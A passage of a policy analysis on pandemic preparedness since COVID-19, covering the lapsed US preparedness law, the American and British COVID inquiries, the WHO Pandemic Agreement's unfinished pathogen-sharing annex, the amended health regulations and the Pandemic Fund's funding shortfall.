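The authorisations in the 2019 law ran until the end of September 2023. That July, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a renewal on a party-line vote, because Democrats wanted it to include measures against drug shortages and Republicans did not. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders, who then chaired the health committee, wanted companies to charge reasonable prices for medicines they had developed with federal money. Neither chamber passed a renewal before the deadline. In December 2024, negotiators included one in a large year-end spending bill, but after Elon Musk and Trump attacked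 the bill, House leaders dropped the renewal and most of the other health measures.

Both parties broadly supported having a stockpile and disaster medical teams. These disputes were mostly over other proposals, which members tend to attach to a bill that most of them expect to pass. In 2023 and 2024, preparedness was not urgent enough to make anyone compromise.

On 24 November 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a new bill to renew the lapsed preparedness law, the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act. It covers support for hospitals and health departments, medical countermeasures, the stockpile, coordination between agencies and oversight by Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and unless both chambers pass the bill by then, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

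### What continues without authorisation

Preparedness work has continued. The disaster medical teams can still deploy, and the Medical Reserve Corps has about 268,000 volunteers in more than 700 local units. The interagency body on countermeasures still meets regularly. ASPR's regional emergency coordinators plan and train with hospitals and local governments. They were busy this year when Typhoon Sinlaku struck Saipan, an American island in the Pacific with only two dialysis centres.

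The storm flooded one of the two dialysis centres. The other took in its patients and then lost power, and a patient who goes five days without dialysis may die. The coordinators, who had run cyclone exercises in Samoa the previous September, worked with federal emergency managers and army engineers to get the second centre one of the few generators on the island. No patient died, according to ASPR's *A Promise Kept on Saipan* (2026), the agency's account of its own work, which also argues for the law.

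The losses are less visible. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) that the lapse has created uncertainty for health agencies, companies and supply chains. This matters most to a company developing a product such as an anthrax treatment, which may take ten years and have the government as its only large customer. The company can see from yearly appropriations what BARDA can spend now, but an authorisation would give it some idea of what Congress intends for the next few years.

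The lapse also leaves agencies without the changes to their powers that a renewal usually brings. ASPR, for example, has asked Congress to consider letting it hire directly for the disaster medical teams, which would speed up recruitment. Congress last fully renewed the country's main preparedness law in 2019, so it has not yet revised the whole law in light of COVID-19, although the 2022 act changed parts of it.

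A lapsed programme may also be easier to cut. The administration's 2027 budget would eliminate the Hospital Preparedness Program, whose authorisation ran out with the others. The administration might have proposed this anyway, but the programme's defenders can no longer point to a current law authorising a specific amount for it.

### Why the law could not fill the office

A statute that requires an office cannot make a president staff it. The president chooses OPPR's director without a Senate vote, and most of the other staff came on loan from agencies that also answer to him. Congress can hold hearings or withhold other White House money, but few members would start a fight with the president over an office of 15 people. A lawsuit would also be difficult, because the plaintiff would have to show that an empty coordinating office had harmed them in particular.

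Congress has more leverage over ASPR than over OPPR, because the Senate has to confirm ASPR's head, while senators had no OPPR nominee to bargain over. In July 2026 Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the health committee, supported Sean Kaufman's nomination to lead ASPR only after HHS officials assured him that Kaufman would stay out of vaccine policy, according to CIDRAP's *Nominees to lead CDC, pandemic preparedness office move forward in Senate committee*. Such assurances can be unreliable, and critics still fault Cassidy for relying on similar ones when he voted to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary.

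ASPR's programmes also have companies, hospitals and volunteers across the country to defend them. OPPR served other federal agencies, some of which may have been happy to work without an office arbitrating between them, and the people who complained most about its closure were former officials and health security experts. Congress might have protected OPPR better by giving it a task that outsiders needed every year, such as approving a plan before states could draw their preparedness grants. A president who left the office empty would then have delayed money that governors were expecting.

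The statute kept the office in existence, so the White House could fill it in July 2026 without asking Congress. But that was a small advantage, because Idowu returned to the NSC that same month in a post that didn't need a statute.

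## Official inquiries into COVID-19 in the United States and Britain

Congress created the White House pandemic office before any official body had established what went wrong in 2020. Sekar (2023), in *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*, describes the law that created the office as the first set of cross-cutting reforms to pandemic policy since COVID-19 began. The law's sponsors also wanted an inquiry, but Congress never set one up. Britain's government set up its inquiry in June 2022, and it has now published seven reports.

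### The commission that Congress dropped

The American proposals followed the model of the 9/11 Commission, which Congress and President George W. Bush created in 2002. It had five members from each party and could subpoena documents and witnesses. It reported in July 2004, and by December Congress had adopted one of its main recommendations, putting the intelligence agencies under a new national director.

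Members of Congress began proposing a similar commission on COVID-19 in 2020. Patty Murray and Richard Burr, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate health committee, included one in their PREVENT Pandemics Act as an independent task force. The bill still contained the task force when it advanced in the Senate in March 2022 (The Washington Times, 2022). In December, negotiators moved parts of the act into the year-end spending law but left out the task force. Axios (2022) reported the omission, citing congressional aides, but gave no reason for it. On 20 December, two weeks before that Congress ended, a senator proposed the task force again in a separate bill. The bill tracker Congress Docket (2022) lists no action on that bill after it was referred to committee the same day.

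The politics of that month suggest a reason, though this is an inference. Republicans had just won the House and could soon run their own investigation. Democrats held the White House, and Biden's officials had by then managed the response for longer than Trump's. A balanced commission would have examined both presidents, so neither party's leaders had much to gain from insisting on one. After the spending law passed, Joseph Lieberman, a former senator who had helped write the law creating the 9/11 Commission, still suggested a similar commission for COVID-19 in a statement from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense.

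### What the Americans got instead

Philip Zelikow, who had directed the 9/11 Commission's staff, had been preparing for an official inquiry since early 2021 with foundation funding. The 34 specialists in his Covid Crisis Group spoke to nearly 300 people and, when no commission appeared, published their findings in April 2023 as a book, *Lessons from the Covid War*. They argued that the United States had excellent science but its governments lacked the practical means to apply it. Officials could order schools to close, for example, but could offer little help in reopening them safely. In the group's view, Trump made a weak system worse, but the system would have struggled under any president.

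The group could not compel anyone to talk or hand over documents, and nobody in government had to answer its recommendations.

The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, under Republican control from January 2023, had subpoena power. Its members and staff reviewed more than a million pages of documents, questioned more than 30 witnesses in private and held public hearings. In a 520-page report published in December 2024, the majority concluded that the virus had probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, that long lockdowns had done more harm than good, and that Operation Warp Speed had been a success. In a separate report, the Democratic members said that two years of work had not established where the virus came from and that the majority had spent much of the time attacking public health officials.

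The subcommittee did affect individual organisations. Members of both parties criticised EcoHealth Alliance, a research group that had passed federal money to the Wuhan laboratory, and HHS barred the group from federal funding in January 2025. But the subcommittee could not make any agency adopt its wider recommendations, and it dissolved when that Congress ended. In April 2025 the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with a page that drew on the majority's report to argue for the laboratory theory.

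### The British inquiry's powers, cost and timetable

Heather Hallett, a retired appeal court judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry alone. Under the Inquiries Act 2005 she can require people to give evidence on oath and produce documents, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime. In 2023 the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, went to court to avoid giving her Boris Johnson's unredacted WhatsApp messages, and lost. Hallett cannot rule on civil or criminal liability or oblige a government to carry out her recommendations. The act does not require ministers to reply to them, but she set her own deadline of six months for replies to her first report, according to the inquiry.

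Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, divided its work into ten modules and publishes a report on each, so some findings appear years before the inquiry ends. Public hearings ran from June 2023 to March 2026, and the first report came out in July 2024. UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) gives the timetable. Reports on children, the economic response and the effects on society are still to come. By autumn 2025 the inquiry had cost roughly £190 million, and the government had spent more than £100 million on lawyers and staff to respond to it.

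### What Hallett has found so far

In her first report, on preparedness, Hallett found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans centred on influenza and its main strategy dated from 2011. Too many bodies shared responsibility, advisers were prone to groupthink, and officials had not acted on many of the lessons of a large influenza exercise in 2016. She made ten recommendations.

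Her second report, in November 2025, examined political decisions and judged the response of all four UK governments "too little, too late". According to NEN's *COVID verdict*, she concluded that the lockdowns saved lives but had become inevitable only because of what those governments did and failed to do. She cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier in March 2020 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave.

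Reports on hospitals and on vaccines followed. In a July 2026 report, she criticised the waste of billions of pounds on protective equipment. She also called the "VIP lane" misguided; it gave priority to suppliers with political contacts. She wants a pool of officials trained in emergency buying, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026). Her report on care homes appeared in October and the one on testing and contact tracing on 19 November. If ministers keep to six months for each response, they will answer the July, October and November reports between January and May 2027.

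### How the government replied

In its January 2025 reply to the first report, the UK Government (2025) said it "broadly agrees" with the recommendations. The detail is less agreeable. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), an update from that July, and later documents show what ministers did with each one:

| Recommendation of July 2024 | Government action |
|---|---|
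| One cabinet-level committee, chaired by the prime minister or deputy, and fewer bodies beneath it | Created the committee under another senior minister; closed the recommendation |
| Put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for the largest emergencies and abolish the system of lead departments | Gave the Cabinet Office a joint lead; kept the system |
| Stop relying on a single worst-case scenario for each risk | Added outside experts; planned a review of the method |
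| One UK-wide strategy for civil emergencies | Declined a single document as unwieldy; published a resilience plan and a pandemic strategy |
| Better data and research for pandemics | Launched a shared feed of reports on biological threats, among other projects |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Held one in 2025; planned yearly national exercises, on varying risks, to 2030 |
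| Publish each exercise's findings within three months | Promised publication, but in up to 12 months |
| Report to Parliament at least every three years | Reports every year; closed the recommendation |
| Use outside "red teams" to challenge official plans | Planned a pilot for autumn 2025 and a wider service for autumn 2026 |
| An independent body, set up by law, to examine preparedness | Declined; set up expert panels |

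Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, pointed out that Hallett had called the independent body the "most important" of her ten recommendations. The government objected that auditors, a parliamentary committee and existing advisers already examine its plans. Hallett wrote to the responsible minister, Pat McFadden, in March 2025. In his reply, *CDL letter to Baroness Hallett*, McFadden (2025) promised that a review already under way would cover "further independent scrutiny", and the panels followed in July. An outsider chairs each panel, the members read plans and interview officials, and the government has promised to publish their conclusions along with what it did in response. This is a real concession, and Hallett's persistence may have helped to get it. But the panels depend on the Cabinet Office, one of the bodies they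 examine, to instruct its own training academy to convene them.

"Closed" also may not mean that a recommendation was carried out. The first recommendation gave ministers until July 2026 to reduce the number of committees dealing with emergencies. The Cabinet Office closed it a year early, citing the new committee and better-run risk boards, but did not report any reduction. In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) counted "dozens of committees, strategies, action plans and frameworks" on resilience, with much overlap and duplication, and concluded that the government "appears complacent". The report covered everything from undersea cables to antibiotics and included local plans in its count, so its criticism is not of pandemic planning alone, but Hallett had made much the same complaint two years earlier.

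Ministers also kept their discretion in their March 2026 reply to the second report. Hallett wanted emergency regulations made without prior parliamentary approval to expire, typically after two months. The UK Government (2026) called expiry clauses useful but left their use to the government of the day. It refused to make assessments of children's rights compulsory, arguing that officials would fill them in mechanically. It said it would publish scientific advice papers "as and when appropriate". New Zealand's cabinet, responding to its own royal commission in July, agreed to publish, within five working days, the advice behind major decisions on individual rights.

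The New Zealand reply also shows that a count of accepted recommendations reveals little. Ministers accepted all 63 recommendations "in some form" but only 21 in full, according to the New Zealand Government's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026).

### Exercise Pegasus and the new strategy

The clearest practical result in Britain is the national exercise of autumn 2025, the largest pandemic simulation the country has held. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local emergency planners. Parallel Parliament (2025), which republishes parliamentary records, has the minister's account. On three days between 18 September and 30 October, participants responded to the emergence of a new virus, then tried to contain it, then tried to limit its effects. The planners chose an enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness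 but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Because the virus was not influenza, officials could not rely on an influenza plan. Hallett had identified that reliance as a weakness.

The government used early findings in the pandemic strategy it published in March 2026, about six months later than first planned. According to the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, the strategy fulfils a promise in the reply to Hallett and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, by HEFMA, a trade body for hospital estates managers, puts the investment in the strategy at around £1 billion, though it is not clear how much of that will recur.

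The full report on the exercise is due this winter, more than a year after the third day. In fairness to ministers, they had scheduled a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026. But the 2016 exercise also exposed serious gaps, and officials had not fixed many of them when COVID-19 arrived.

### Does an inquiry produce reform?

Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we've launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* gives the fullest outside tally of progress. By September 2026 the group had rated 11 of the first 36 recommendations as on track, 13 as making moderate progress, six as making little progress and six as rejected. The group campaigned for the inquiry and wants ministers to do more, so its ratings may be strict. The Cabinet Office has run its own public dashboard since November 2025 and updated it last week.

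The families also cite the record of about 30 inquiries into British healthcare scandals over three decades. These made more than 1,400 recommendations, of which only one in five was fully implemented. A later article for Care Rights UK is more cautious, reporting that researchers could find evidence that around 300 had been implemented. Some of the others may have been carried out without leaving a record. Even so, governments clearly ignore many inquiry recommendations.

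The main argument against inquiries is that they take too long. Hallett's first report came more than four years after the first lockdown, long after Kingdon's policy window might be expected to close, whereas the Kemeny Commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident took seven months. The British government had also made some changes before Hallett reported. In their January 2025 reply, ministers listed improvements that included a fuller public register of risks, a biological security strategy, a national centre for crisis data and mobile phone alerts, all introduced before her report. The yearly statement to Parliament that closed one of her recommendations had also begun earlier, in December 2023. By Birkland's standard, a finding has to lead to the change, so these do not count as results of the inquiry.

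The delay probably made agreement easier to get. Labour had taken office two weeks before the first report, so the new ministers could accept severe criticism of the old planning system without admitting any fault, whereas a report in 2022 would have gone to the people it criticised. But the delay did not make ministers more willing to give up control. They accepted exercises, guidance and a committee, and rejected the changes that would have moved power away from departments or given an outside body the right to judge them.

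An inquiry is also supposed to provide a shared account of events. Britain came closer to one than the United States, partly because Hallett's terms of reference did not include the origin of the virus, the question that divided the House subcommittee. But even a careful official account may not stay out of party politics for long. New Zealand's health minister presented his reply to the royal commission as a lesson from "the previous Labour Government's mistakes".

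The British inquiry, unlike the American process, has produced a group of people with a reason to keep asking about reforms. Patashnik argues that reforms are fragile when nobody defends them after they pass. In Britain, bereaved families now track what ministers do about 36 recommendations, including the six the families count as rejected, and they plan to continue for years. No comparable group was watching when the White House pandemic office lost its staff. An American commission might have produced one, as the 9/11 Commission did with victims' relatives.

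Much of what Britain has done would fail the first durability test, because it rests on cabinet decisions and guidance that a prime minister can drop without a vote. Some of it has outlasted a change of government, as Labour kept the Conservatives' yearly statement and their biological security strategy. Ministers have also agreed to review the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on emergencies, as part of an exercise due before Parliament by March 2027. That review could lead to legislation covering more of the new system.

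## The WHO Pandemic Agreement and the Pandemic Fund

WHO's member states set out to write a treaty because they wanted commitments that would be harder to undo than the cabinet decisions behind much of Britain's response. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not yet bind any country, because none can sign it until negotiators finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. The Pandemic Fund, which pays for preparedness in poorer countries, has made grants since 2023, but with a small fraction of the money its founders thought necessary.

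### Samples in exchange for vaccines

When a new virus appears, laboratories elsewhere need a sample of it, or at least its genetic sequence, to design tests, vaccines and drugs. The country with the first patients can supply both but may get little in return. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories because an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia did not expect to be able to afford. Settling the dispute took four years of talks. Under the resulting 2011 framework, manufacturers that use WHO's influenza network commit by contract to help in a pandemic, for example by providing a share of their vaccines.

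Nothing similar existed for coronaviruses. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa reported the omicron variant quickly and openly. Within days, many rich countries banned flights from the region, where most people had not yet received a first vaccine dose.

The Pandemic Agreement would extend the influenza bargain to other dangerous pathogens through the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Countries would share samples and sequences through designated laboratories and databases. Manufacturers that joined would sign contracts with WHO, and in a pandemic each would aim to make 20 per cent of its output available to WHO as it was produced. They would donate at least half of that share and sell WHO the rest at an affordable price. A company making 50 million doses a month would aim to set aside 10 million, at least 5 million of them free. The main text leaves most of the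 working rules to the annex, including which pathogens are covered and what companies owe before an outbreak becomes a pandemic.

### How one annex came to hold up the whole agreement

In May 2021 the Independent Panel asked for a pandemic convention within six months. WHO's members took longer than that just to agree to negotiate one, at a special session of the World Health Assembly, their governing body, on 1 December 2021. They set a deadline of May 2024, missed it and adopted the agreement a year later. In the committee vote before adoption, 124 countries voted in favour, none against, and 11 abstained.

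Member states reached agreement partly by moving the hardest question, pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), into an annex due by May 2026. The working group started in July 2025 and missed that deadline as well. After a round of talks that ended on 13 November, members recommitted to having the annex ready for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

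The agreement bars countries from signing it until the Assembly has adopted the annex. This protects poorer countries. If countries could ratify the main text on its own, the richer ones would get the commitments on surveillance and prevention that they wanted, and the poorer ones would have much less to bargain with over vaccines. But the rule also delays the provisions on research, supply chains and health workers.

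Once the annex is finished, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it comes into force. WHO's 2003 tobacco treaty needed only 40 ratifications and came into force 21 months after its adoption. At the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, nine years after COVID-19 began to spread.

Delay also means the talks lose experienced people. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the last stage of the original negotiations, said in September that a long negotiation risks losing the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, recalls that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts while an African country might send one or two. The 47 countries of the Africa Group pooled their experts and spoke as a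 group. Small delegations suffer most when an experienced member leaves. Amprou herself returned in November as the nominee to co-chair the annex talks.

### What still divided states in November 2026

The dispute is mainly about what a country is guaranteed in return for sharing samples and data, and when. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that as the November round opened, Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group and three other countries, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". The group has proposed a "federated model", in which samples and data stay with countries or regions. For access, a manufacturer would have to accept the country's or region's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

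Some governments reply that companies will find a pathogen's genetic sequence somewhere anyway. Pakistan answered that this does not replace timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly only if they can see what they will get in return.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes the September negotiations in more detail. He writes for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and relies largely on unnamed delegates. By his account, governments had nearly agreed on the basic sequence. A country that finds a pathogen would assess the risk, notify WHO and share material through designated bodies, with a permanent identifier attached so that others can trace its use. They had not agreed on whether any of these steps would be legally required.

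They also disagreed about how soon the duty would begin. Many governments, especially in developed countries, want a country to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The European Union worries that a government might otherwise withhold a discovery by saying that it posed no active risk. Other countries want to assess the risk before they report, because their scientists sometimes find new viruses in remote animal populations, where the viruses pose no immediate danger to people.

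The hardest disagreement concerned outbreaks that never become pandemics. WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern for a disease such as Ebola or mpox long before a pandemic, and usually no pandemic follows. According to Ramakrishnan's sources, some developed countries wanted access to these pathogens but would not promise vaccines or drugs at that stage. One delegate from a developing country said their side would accept no duty to share pathogens unless that changed. That position is reasonable because a country fighting Ebola needs treatment during that outbreak and gains nothing from a contract that applies only to pandemics.

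Even the choice of a single word had financial consequences. Most developed countries wanted the definition of a pandemic pathogen to use "including" before a list and a set of criteria, which would leave the definition open. Many developing countries wanted "comprised of", so that everyone would know which pathogens the benefits applied to.

James Love, who runs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, thinks linking access to benefits is a mistake. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he argues that the link gives poor leverage because a company can often get a pathogen from another source and nobody can reliably prove which sequence it used. He would impose the obligation to share benefits when governments authorise and buy pandemic products, because that is when they have real power over manufacturers.

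COVID-19 supports the first half of his argument. Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence in January 2020, and Moderna used it to design a vaccine within days, without owing anyone anything in return. But his remedy would depend on regulators in the big markets imposing duties on their own drug companies, and those markets' governments are mostly the ones now resisting firmer commitments. Developing countries have kept using access to pathogens as leverage because they have little else to withhold.

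### Why amending the old rules was easier

While the treaty talks dragged on, the same governments amended the International Health Regulations, which oblige 196 countries to report outbreaks that might spread across borders. The regulations were last rewritten in 2005, after SARS. The Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, in the same session at which it gave the treaty negotiators their extra year, and they came into force on 19 September 2025.

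The main change was a second, higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency." WHO can now declare one when a disease is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. In January 2020 it could declare only an international emergency, and when its director-general called COVID-19 a pandemic that March, the word had no legal effect. The amendments also require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. They set up a committee to help countries comply and a mechanism to coordinate finance, but the mechanism has no new money.

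WHO's constitution treats regulations and treaties differently, which explains much of the contrast. A treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, while amended regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. A government that takes no action because it is distracted, short of lawyers or facing a divided parliament is therefore bound by the amended regulations but not by the treaty.

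The amendments were also easier to accept, partly because they covered less. Negotiators had dropped early proposals that would have made some WHO recommendations binding, and they left the argument over vaccines and pathogens to the treaty. Health ministries already had offices that dealt with WHO under the old regulations, so they could adjust an existing routine. On the durability tests, the change is in law and has staff in most countries, but it has no money of its own.

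The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, a day before the deadline. Its health secretary and secretary of state argued that the changes would give WHO undue influence over American policy. Italy also rejected them. *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that Italy told the UN in September 2026 that the changes stretched WHO's role beyond its constitution and impinged on national sovereignty. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denies this, and the Pandemic Agreement expressly states that WHO has no power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates. Countries that reject the amendments remain under the older rules, so WHO now works with two sets of rules.

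### The American withdrawal

Donald Trump ordered the United States out of WHO on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The order also pulled American negotiators out of the treaty talks.

The United States had been WHO's largest funder, giving about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023, and it left with roughly $260 million in dues unpaid. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and set out to cut its staff by nearly a quarter. The remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 per cent. This gives WHO more of the recurring money it had long wanted, but does not come close to replacing the US contribution.

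The damage to the treaty is harder to measure. Amprou says that the US withdrawal and several wars repeatedly got in the way of the original negotiations. The other members still adopted the agreement four months after Trump's order, and some may have been more willing to agree because they wanted to show that WHO could function without Washington. The longer-term problem is that American companies make many of the products that are supposed to be shared under the annex. They could still sign contracts with WHO, but their government will not push them to. Since late 2025 Washington has also been negotiating health deals directly with African governments, and in drafts it asked them to share samples with the United States. Each deal would make it easier for American laboratories to get pathogens without the PABS system.

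### A fund without a regular income

The Pandemic Fund started much faster than the treaty. The World Bank's board approved it in June 2022, and the G20 launched it that November. It makes grants to low- and middle-income countries for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. Recipient governments have as many seats on its board as donor governments, which may be why it has avoided the kind of dispute that has stalled the annex.

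The Pandemic Fund was based on a 2022 estimate by the World Bank and WHO, cited in the fund's *Building Pandemic Resilience* (2024), that poorer countries would need another $10.5 billion a year from abroad for five years, and about twice as much from their own budgets. The other sums below are totals since the fund began, taken from the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) and a Pandemic Fund factsheet (2026).

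| Item | Amount | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money needed from abroad, per year | $10.5 billion | 2022 estimate |
| Pledged to the fund by 28 contributors | nearly $3 billion | June 2026 |
| Received from contributors | $1.73 billion | June 2025 |
| Awarded in grants | $1.4 billion | June 2026 |
| Transferred to the agencies running the projects | $225 million | June 2025 |

The pledges come to about $0.8 billion a year, or 8 per cent of the estimated need. The fund prefers to quote a portfolio of $11.5 billion, which adds $6.1 billion from development banks and other international partners and $4 billion from the recipients' own budgets. Some of that added money is surely new, but the partners would probably have spent some of it anyway, and the total does not separate the two.

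The gap between grants awarded and money transferred also looks bad. By June 2025 the fund had earned $169 million in interest on its unspent balance, equal to three-quarters of what it had sent to projects. The gap exists partly because projects run for several years and draw their money in stages, and because the board had approved more than half of its funding only in the previous twelve months. But the fund will have trouble persuading finance ministers that it urgently needs more money while it holds $1.6 billion.

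In 2024 the Pandemic Fund set out to raise at least $2 billion for the two years from July 2025. At a pledging event in Rio de Janeiro on 31 October, the Pandemic Fund (2024) announced $982 million from ten countries. Up to $667 million of this was to come from the United States, where Trump won the presidential election five days later. By June 2025 the United States had paid $700 million of the $1,117 million it had pledged since the fund began. The remaining $417 million was the only pledge in the fund's accounts without a signed agreement.

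The fund's total pledges have risen from just over $2 billion in April 2024 to nearly $3 billion, so the campaign seems to have raised no more than half its target. Excluding the unsigned American pledge, it raised less than a third. Grant applicants have requested more than six times the money available.

The early results are encouraging. The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026), a statement by its board, reports training for more than 140,000 workers. It also applies the 7-1-7 standard, which gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one more to notify the authorities and another seven to complete its first response. Projects tracked 31 outbreaks this way, and 52 per cent met all three targets, compared with 14 per cent in the fund's previous report. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier report covered far fewer outbreaks and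 the figures come from a subset of projects.

The fund passes the durability test that the White House pandemic office failed, because people use it between emergencies. But it lacks reliable recurring money. No donor has to contribute each year, and a single election put at risk two-thirds of what the fund had raised in Rio.

### The UN meeting of September 2026

Heads of state and ministers met at the UN General Assembly on 25 September but failed to approve a declaration on pandemics by consensus. The United States objected to "divisive ideologies" in the text and to its mention of the unfinished annex. The EU said it backed the declaration's main objective but disliked its support for compulsory licensing, by which a government lets other firms make a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent. India insisted that the declaration not prejudge the annex.

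The Assembly took up the text again on 12 October and adopted it by 153 votes to three. Argentina and Israel joined the United States in voting against it, while New Zealand and Paraguay abstained (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026). The declaration welcomes the Pandemic Agreement and calls for stronger cooperation. It is not binding, so it left the practical decisions on the annex and the money unchanged.

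The meeting also had to compete for attention. ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that pandemics no longer dominate the annual gathering, which now focuses on wars, natural disasters and this year's main worry, artificial intelligence. An Ebola outbreak in Congo, the fastest-growing on record, was spreading at the time. If Downs was right about how alarm fades, this shift is roughly what one would expect six years after COVID-19 began, though a live epidemic did strikingly little to reverse it.

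### Three explanations

Conflict between rich and poor states over benefits is the obvious explanation for the stalled annex, and the bargaining record supports it. Governments agree on most of the steps for sharing a pathogen but get stuck whenever a step has to be matched with a vaccine or a contract. This conflict does not explain every problem with the reforms, however. Rich and poor countries agreed on how to run the Pandemic Fund, yet it is still short of money. The United States and Italy objected to the new health regulations on sovereignty grounds, and neither was asking for a larger share of vaccines.

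David Manheim, a researcher who works on biosecurity and AI policy, attributes the failure to health-security bodies starting too late. The treaty's timeline supports this view. Negotiators published their first full draft in February 2023, three months before WHO declared the emergency over, so most of the hard bargaining took place after the public had lost interest.

Governments moved faster after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in five months, and it came into force a month later. They already had guidelines from the previous year to work from, which gave them the ready proposal that Kingdon's theory requires. They were also agreeing to share information about accidents, which requires giving up far less than sharing vaccines does.

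An early start would not have been enough, though. The Pandemic Fund opened while COVID-19 was still an official emergency and raised its first $2 billion with little trouble, but then struggled to refill. The amended regulations were adopted a year after the emergency ended. Manheim's account fits the treaty best, because a treaty needs each government to act separately, and every month of delay gives more of them a reason not to. It fits less well for the regulations, where a government's silence counts as consent, and for the fund, where the main difficulty is getting donors to pay again every few years.

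Garrett Wallace Brown, Roger Bate and David Bell make a different criticism, that the whole agenda is out of proportion to the risk. They argue that better laboratories and surveillance find outbreaks that would once have gone unnoticed, so a rising count does not prove that the danger is rising. They also point to other uses for the money. The World Bank and WHO estimate implies spending more than $30 billion a year, two-thirds of it from the budgets of countries where malaria and tuberculosis kill people every day. Malaria alone kills about 600,000 people a year.

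They are right about detection, and officials should stop arguing from outbreak counts. But the case for spending doesn't depend on the risk rising. The modellers cited earlier estimate a 20 per cent chance per decade of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19, and the fund uses a figure of $24 trillion for the cost of such a pandemic. Together, these figures imply an expected loss of about $530 billion a year. Preparedness costing $31.5 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented 6 per cent of that loss. Critics can object that much of the $24 trillion came from closures that governments chose. Halving the loss for that reason would raise the break-even point to 12 per cent, which still seems within reach of a programme that catches outbreaks early.

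This sum is for the whole world, and the criticism is much stronger when applied to the budget of a single poor country. Such a country would pay for surveillance now and protect fewer of its own children from malaria, while most of the economic benefit would go to richer places. Recipient governments seem to see it this way. They have put $4 billion of their own money into the fund's projects over three rounds of grants, which is a real commitment, but under the 2022 estimate they would need to contribute about $21 billion every year.

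## Cuts to mRNA vaccine research and new limits on public health powers

The treaty and the Pandemic Fund have fallen short because governments did less than they had said was needed. In two other areas, American governments actively moved away from what preparedness experts wanted, which was faster vaccines and health officials who could act early. In 2025 the federal government began winding down its work on mRNA, the technology behind the first COVID-19 vaccines, and since 2021 many state legislatures have restricted what health officials can order.

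### A faster way to make vaccines

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions for building proteins. An mRNA vaccine contains the instructions for one piece of a virus. The recipient's cells make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognise it. To target a new virus, a manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the production process.

The Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed in 2020 as a partnership between HHS and the Department of Defense. It backed six main vaccine candidates, which used mRNA and other technologies (DCAT Value Chain Insights, *US Gov’t Winding Down Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development*, 2025). The government ordered doses and paid for factories during trials so that companies could start production before they had results. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would lose the money. American regulators eventually authorised four of the six,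 starting with the two mRNA vaccines in December 2020.

In 2021 the G7 countries endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and early manufacture within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Biden's plan that September had the same target. The mission's main promoter is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations set up in 2017 to pay for vaccines against diseases that offer companies little profit. Much of the work has to happen before an outbreak, when researchers design and test prototype vaccines for the most worrying virus families so that they only have to adapt one when a new member appears. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated in 2024 that meeting the target for COVID-19 would have prevented about 8 million more deaths by the end of 2021.

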